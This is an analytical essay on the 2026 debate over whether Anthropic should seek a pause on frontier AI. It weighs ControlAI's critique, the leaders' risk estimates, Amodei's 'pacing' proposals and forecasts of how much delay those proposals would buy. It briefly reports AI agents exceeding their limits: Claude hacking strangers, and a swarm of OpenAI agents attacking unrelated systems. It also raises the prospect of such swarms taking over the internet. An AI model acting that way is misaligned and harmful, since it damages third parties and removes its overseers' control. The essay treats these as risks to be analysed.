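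Anthropic's own rules partly meet the marchers' demand that everyone stop. The third RSP has an appendix of "competitor-contingent commitments", which Anthropic kept in the July 2026 version. They are meant to keep the company in line with its industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. But the recommendations ask developers for strong arguments that their models are safe, so a developer with a good enough argument could go on training.

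Amodei came closest to answering this in his November essay, although he was not writing about the marches. He calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and a conditional promise addresses only the first objection. Someone who expects great benefits from AI and thinks companies can build it safely has a reason to continue even if everyone else stops. This position is coherent, but it means that "others will build it anyway" is only part of why Anthropic builds frontier AI. People who accept the company's strategy for that reason alone have not accepted its chief executive's full case for it.

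The promise of a conditional pause would be hard to put into practice because Chinese companies would also have to stop, and somebody would have to verify that they had. Those obstacles make it unlikely to achieve much, but they are a poor reason not to offer it.

### ControlAI and "When AI builds itself"

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about recursive self-improvement, and wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. News outlets around the world reported that Anthropic was urging a global pause. ControlAI replied that Anthropic had not urged one, and accused the company of using vague statements as a deliberate strategy to let each audience hear what it wanted.

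ControlAI's evidence included Jack Clark's CNN interview with Anderson Cooper. Cooper asked about the risks, and according to ControlAI, Clark sidestepped the possibility of losing control. He talked instead about whether people could verify and trust AI systems, which he compared to hundreds or thousands of new colleagues turning up in a newsroom. A LessWrong commenter then posted Clark's full answer. Clark began by acknowledging that some science-fiction stories start this way, and after the newsroom comparison he ended by asking how people could keep control of fleets of AI scientists far larger and faster than any before. ControlAI had left out that closing question, which addressed loss of control.

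Cooper also asked whether Anthropic wanted the whole industry to slow down or pause. ControlAI quoted only the start of Clark's reply, where he said that Anthropic had built powerful technology and would keep building it, though it did note that this was how the answer "opened". Clark went on to say that the industry was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal. He suggested that at some point people might want to ease off and concentrate on using existing scientific advances. The full reply closely matches what Anthropic had written in the post, so it is poor evidence that the company was telling different audiences different things.

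ControlAI's headline claim that Anthropic did not call for a pause is correct, and the commenters who defended Clark agreed. ControlAI's claim that the company made "no concrete commitments" is wrong as stated, because Anthropic had promised to organise discussions with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies and to publish the results. But these promises don't restrict what Anthropic builds, which was ControlAI's real concern.

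The charge of deliberate vagueness is weaker. One commenter pointed out that ControlAI quoted only two sentences of a post that explained Anthropic's reasoning at some length. Another argued that someone who expects AI to go well with reasonable precautions can sincerely want the option to pause later without wanting to pause now. The same position sounds like hedging to a reader who expects extinction. ControlAI's comparison with OpenAI, which relies partly on the fact that Anthropic's co-founders used to work there, adds little.

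ControlAI's best point relies on Anthropic's own statements, not on the interview. It quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, calling the decision to allow recursive self-improvement the "ultimate risk", while the company works towards it. That is a real tension, though Anthropic can reply that it wants to get there carefully.

ControlAI also predicted that Amodei might become quieter in opposing a pause and that the companies' actions would hardly change. By the end of November, Amodei was still opposing a pause in public. Anthropic had delayed training its next model but was still building frontier AI, so the second prediction was about half right.

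The episode fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic makes calls to stop look extreme. For a week in June, newspapers wrongly reported that a leading AI company wanted a pause, which probably made the idea more respectable.

### The choices that cost Anthropic money

In October, Nathan Calvin, who is not a pause campaigner, listed nine complaints about whether Anthropic behaves like the company it says it is. Mowshowitz reproduces all nine. Four concern growth: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and Claude's role in AI development, where it now "leads" 26% of tasks. Besides the RSP and the leaked bill, Calvin objected to a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. He also cited a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for incidents where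 Claude had hacked strangers. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

After the White House announced its September accord with AI companies, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". If that were true, every company that cared about safety would have to try to be first, and each would have a respectable reason to go faster. But Amodei wrote in November that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

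Amodei called the growth items ordinary business and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the comment, the letter and the draft bill better. He then gave his own list of safety choices that had cost the company money. Besides its work on state laws, these included strict filters against biological weapons, a clash with the Department of War, support for export controls and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei also cited Anthropic's decisions to hold back its Mythos model for four months and to turn away companies under Chinese control.

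Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive and doesn't think they were schemes, though he believes other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The choices are good evidence against the idea that Anthropic's concern for safety is only marketing. They are a much weaker answer to the charge that it makes racing respectable, because that charge assumes people have reason to trust the company. A cynical company with no safety record would do little to make careful racing look respectable. The delay to Mythos is the most useful example because it shows a frontier company giving up time as well as money.

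### Leading the race, or stopping alone

CA23, whose long critique appeared on LessWrong on 29 November, thinks Anthropic plans to race to the most capable controllable AI, pause, and then complete the jump to superintelligence. The company would then gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that would end the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 infers this plan from the company's behaviour.

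CA23 acknowledges that lasting safety from catastrophe is very hard to achieve and that few other people have a complete plan for it. It grants that Anthropic's plan might even be the best available if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. It also considers whether the moral failings of present-day humans might justify Anthropic in gathering power, an argument the company would probably not want to make in public. The practical objection is that Anthropic is unlikely to have even a month's lead when it needs one.

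Mowshowitz has a simpler objection, which doesn't depend on whether CA23 is right about the plan. He argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, Anthropic draws competitors into both races. Nobody has to admire Anthropic for this to happen, because a better model gives competitors a commercial reason to catch up. Amodei concedes the effect, so he and Mowshowitz disagree only about whether better safety practices make up for it. This is the best-supported way Anthropic could be making the race worse, and it has little to do with respectability.

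The obvious remedy is for Anthropic to stop, and Scott Alexander and Geoffrey Irving disagree about what that would achieve. In case there is no global pause, Alexander wants to preserve the option for safety-minded companies to stop together at the last possible moment, for as long as their joint lead lasts. A company that stops now uses up its lead while its models are less useful for alignment research, for what Alexander considers a tiny improvement in the chance of a global pause.

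The company would lose less in the temporary pause that Irving proposes, because it would keep its staff and could resume training. A developer that keeps its staff through a pause of a few months can still do safety research, which answers much of the RSP's argument against pausing alone. The company could also define the pause to suit its existing teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with every other company, and tighten the definition later as others joined.

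Irving's plan doesn't show that anyone would follow. The earlier *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that a long, enforced global pause would reduce risk significantly, but that a Western pause on large training runs would have more ambiguous effects if chip production continued, because companies could resume training with far more hardware. Irving's plan is therefore more convincing as a low-stakes experiment than as a way to stop the race.

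Anthropic has since done something like a small version of it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. A commenter added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If CA23 is right about Anthropic's lead, a delay of that length would use up the whole lead.

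The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down without waiting for its competitors, which is more than it promised in its February policy. But Anthropic delayed mainly to improve the model's security and alignment, whereas Irving's pause is also an invitation to other companies to stop.

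## Whether the leaders' risk estimates call for a moratorium

Anthropic's leaders have given numerical estimates of the danger of AI, and critics cite them when arguing that the company should ask for a moratorium. The estimates cover different outcomes over different periods, and whether they support a moratorium depends largely on what each speaker meant.

### What the estimates cover

Amodei gave his best-known range on the Logan Bartlett Show podcast in October 2023, when he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Blaze Media's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* quotes the remark under a headline about AI "destroying humanity", a narrower outcome than the one he described. Amodei added that this left a 75 to 90% chance that people develop the technology and everything goes fine. Taken literally, his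 estimate excludes middling outcomes and the possibility that the world decides not to build the technology.

On 17 September 2025 an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defines p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei didn't adopt that definition in his answer. The 25% figure was the top of his old range, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) still attributed to him three months before the interview. One number from a live interview is weak evidence that he had become more worried.

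On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct, that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Maxwell (2026) reproduces the post in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* and notes that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low.

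Hubinger's estimate may be more alarming than Amodei's, even though the number looks lower. It is a minimum, and it covers only extinction within ten years. Amodei's range covers a wider class of disasters and has no time limit, so the two men could agree about the risk.

Some people thought Hubinger's post was a blunder, or marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that prominent figures had said similar things for years, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who estimates a 10 to 20% chance of extinction. Other experts' estimates fall far outside this range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Such estimates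 are personal judgements about an unprecedented event, so those from Anthropic's leaders are better evidence of what they believe than of how dangerous AI is. Evidence of their beliefs is enough for an argument about whether the company's requests match those beliefs.

### From an estimate to a request

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of faking its safety work. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the work inadequate to the competitive pressure on it, and believed that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such capabilities. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon much more than he disagreed. To get from there to a request for a moratorium, the critics' argument needs several steps:

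1. Anthropic's leaders believe that AI has at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.
2. That is too much risk to impose on everyone for the sake of getting AI's benefits sooner.
3. A moratorium would reduce the risk by more than the regulation Anthropic supports.
4. A request from Anthropic would make a moratorium more likely, without doing more harm than good by damaging the prospects of other laws.
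5. Anthropic should therefore ask for a moratorium.

The risk estimates show only what the leaders believe. An estimate of 25% includes the speaker's guess about what governments and companies will do, so readers can't infer from it how much a moratorium would lower the risk. Even someone who accepts the estimates and thinks a moratorium would reduce the risk could oppose calling for one, depending on what effect the call would have.

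Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose a moratorium would cut the risk from 25% to 10%, and a request from Anthropic would make a moratorium 1 percentage point more likely. Suppose also that a milder law would cut the risk by 5 percentage points, and that the request would make this law 5 percentage points less likely because legislators would come to see all AI safety bills as attempts to shut the industry down.

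| Effect of the request | Change in the law's probability | Risk the law would remove | Change in expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium becomes more likely | +1 percentage point | 15 points | −0.15 points |
| Milder law becomes less likely | −5 percentage points | 5 points | +0.25 points |
| Both together | | | +0.10 points |

If the request had only the first effect, Anthropic should make it, but the two effects together increase the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. That would amount to about eight million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone. The result depends heavily on the second effect's size and direction. If the request made the milder law only 2 percentage points less likely, it would reduce the risk overall, and if it made the milder law look moderate and therefore easier to pass, both effects would favour asking.

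There is little evidence about which way the second effect goes. Amodei blames the SB 1047 campaign for helping to create the coalition against AI regulation, which suggests that asking for too much can backfire. But newspapers reported in June 2026 that Anthropic wanted a global pause, and Obernolte and Trahan still introduced their much milder FRONTIER Act in July. Neither case isolates the effect of a request. Anthropic could also ask for a moratorium while continuing to support weaker laws, as the AI Futures Project does, which should limit the damage.

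### What Anthropic asked for in 2026

Anthropic did ask for stronger regulation as its leaders became more worried. In June it released a legislative proposal alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Testing would be mandatory only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block or reverse a release. Amodei said Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency because the risks were too unclear to write good rules against them.

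Amodei allowed that stronger measures might become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, but he did not want to adopt them before the danger warranted it. This caution is hard to reconcile with his own timetable. In the same essay he wrote that AI could amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, and that Congress can take several years to act. If legislators wait for clear evidence of a threat to humanity before they start drafting a law, it could easily come too late. Amodei proposed laying foundations now so that the government could respond faster later.

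Alex Amadori of ControlAI replied that the proposal did not address catastrophic risk at all, because it restricted the deployment of powerful AI when the world needed to restrict its development. He also criticized having a coalition of democracies take the lead. He argued that everyone would still have to cut corners on safety to win, and that whichever side was losing would have a reason to attack before the coalition's advantage became decisive.

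Nate Soares accused Amodei of "softpedaling" after a franker post from Anthropic, and counted one throwaway line in his essay on the loss of control of AI systems. That count is unfair, because loss of control is one of the four risks that the mandatory tests would cover, and Amodei also discusses AI that might threaten humanity itself. But Soares is right about the proportions, since only one of the essay's five parts is about regulating dangerous models. A LessWrong reader defended the essay and asked what it had missed, apart from models that companies use internally. Amadori answered that internal use was one of the omissions. This omission is serious for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, because a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one without needing permission to release either.

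Amodei's position changed more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

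Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The idea already had support inside the industry. Maxwell reports that more than 1,300 AI workers had signed a letter in July asking the US government for measures to slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI.

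The second part, on 30 November, turned the idea into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and the government could block the training or the use. This answers much of Amadori's complaint about deployment, although the rules would be American and he had asked for global ones.

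The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an expert agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Amodei wanted to rule out what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding, without banning routine uses of AI that companies have relied on for years. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would also extend its six-week training delay if necessary.

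Amodei still rejected a pause. His first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So by December he accepted that AI was advancing too fast and that governments should be able to stop a training run, but he did not accept that they should stop all training runs.

### How much time the November measures would buy

The day after Amodei's second essay, Lifland published estimates of how much its measures would slow AI down. The estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which simulates how AI speeds up AI research.

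| Measure | Assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | It applies throughout the period of rapid acceleration | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
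| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

Lifland calls the assumptions about the longer waiting period generous. Congress is unlikely to pass such a law by January, and Amodei's rule would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so companies might start using smaller upgrades immediately. The medians also come from very wide distributions and depend on the judgements of forecasters who want a pause. They are still the most useful numbers in the dispute, because critics can check them more easily than adjectives such as "substantial".

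The contrast is sharpest for the training delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, but Lifland's model estimates that it slows overall progress by only a few days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the run waits. Both assessments can be right, since Amodei was comparing the delay with the gap between American companies. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. It also measures only when capabilities arrive, whereas Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve security and alignment. If that work succeeds, the resulting AI will be safer even if it arrives almost on time.

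The waiting period does less well by Amodei's own standard. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. On Lifland's figures, the 60 to 90 day period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The agency could lengthen the period, which might make up some of the difference.

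Amodei's fifth principle might do the same, since it would let the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials can measure computing power, but people will dispute decisions about whether a particular model is safe enough for as long as the science of risk assessment is so immature.

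### Safety, time and China

Amodei thinks the risk depends on what developers do, which is a fair objection to anyone who quotes his 25% as though it were a property of the technology. But this doesn't count against a moratorium, since stopping is also a choice that changes the risk. To argue against a moratorium on these grounds, he needs the stronger claim that developers can make the risks "very small" while they continue to advance the frontier.

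Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, though he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Hubinger's post makes the claim harder to defend, because he is in charge of the relevant research at Anthropic and says there is no plan for superintelligence. The two statements are compatible if researchers find a plan in time. Amodei has promised to stop if safe AI looks impossible, which is a demanding condition. Someone could think that safe superintelligence is possible in principle but that nobody will work out how to build it in the next few years. That person would have a good reason to want a pause, but their view would not meet Amodei's condition.

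His position has changed most on the value of delay. In his September essay he argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He described current models, by contrast, as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. This is a reasonable defence of his past opposition to a pause, but it weakens his present opposition, because researchers with so much left to learn from existing models could use a moratorium to study them.

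Delay would also harm patients, which Amodei feels personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A one-year pause would postpone some of those cures, and a halt lasting decades, which MIRI's draft treaty allows for, would deny them to most people now alive. This objection matters most to people who think the risk is already small. If Hubinger's estimate is right, a patient waiting for a cure also has more than a one in ten chance of being killed by AI within the decade, so even a selfish patient might accept some delay if it made AI much safer.

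China is the hardest part of the problem for both sides. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, but he wants a year or two of extra time. Unless export controls widen the lead or China slows down too, American companies can't take that time without falling behind, so Amodei's own plan faces the same obstacle he raises against a pause. He supports tighter controls on chips, and in September he made coordination with China one of his three steps. But he wrote much less about coordination in November, which Lifland took to mean that he thinks a domestic slowdown might be enough.

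Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI helps with the safety research, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. For this reason, the AI Futures Project centres its plan on an international deal, with a pause while governments negotiate.

When Anthropic floated a way to slow or pause AI worldwide in June, Scientific American reports, it pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. It suggested that all the leading developers would have to take part and that they would need a credible way to show they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. Either way, the conditions apply to pacing as well as to a pause. A limit on the speed of research is probably harder to verify than a halt,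 because inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work inside the same data centres.

Pausing first is still risky, because if China kept going, the United States would lose part of its lead before it found out whether a deal was possible. Under Lifland's plan, the United States would resume development if the talks failed, but by Amodei's figures the negotiators would have a year at most before the lead was gone.
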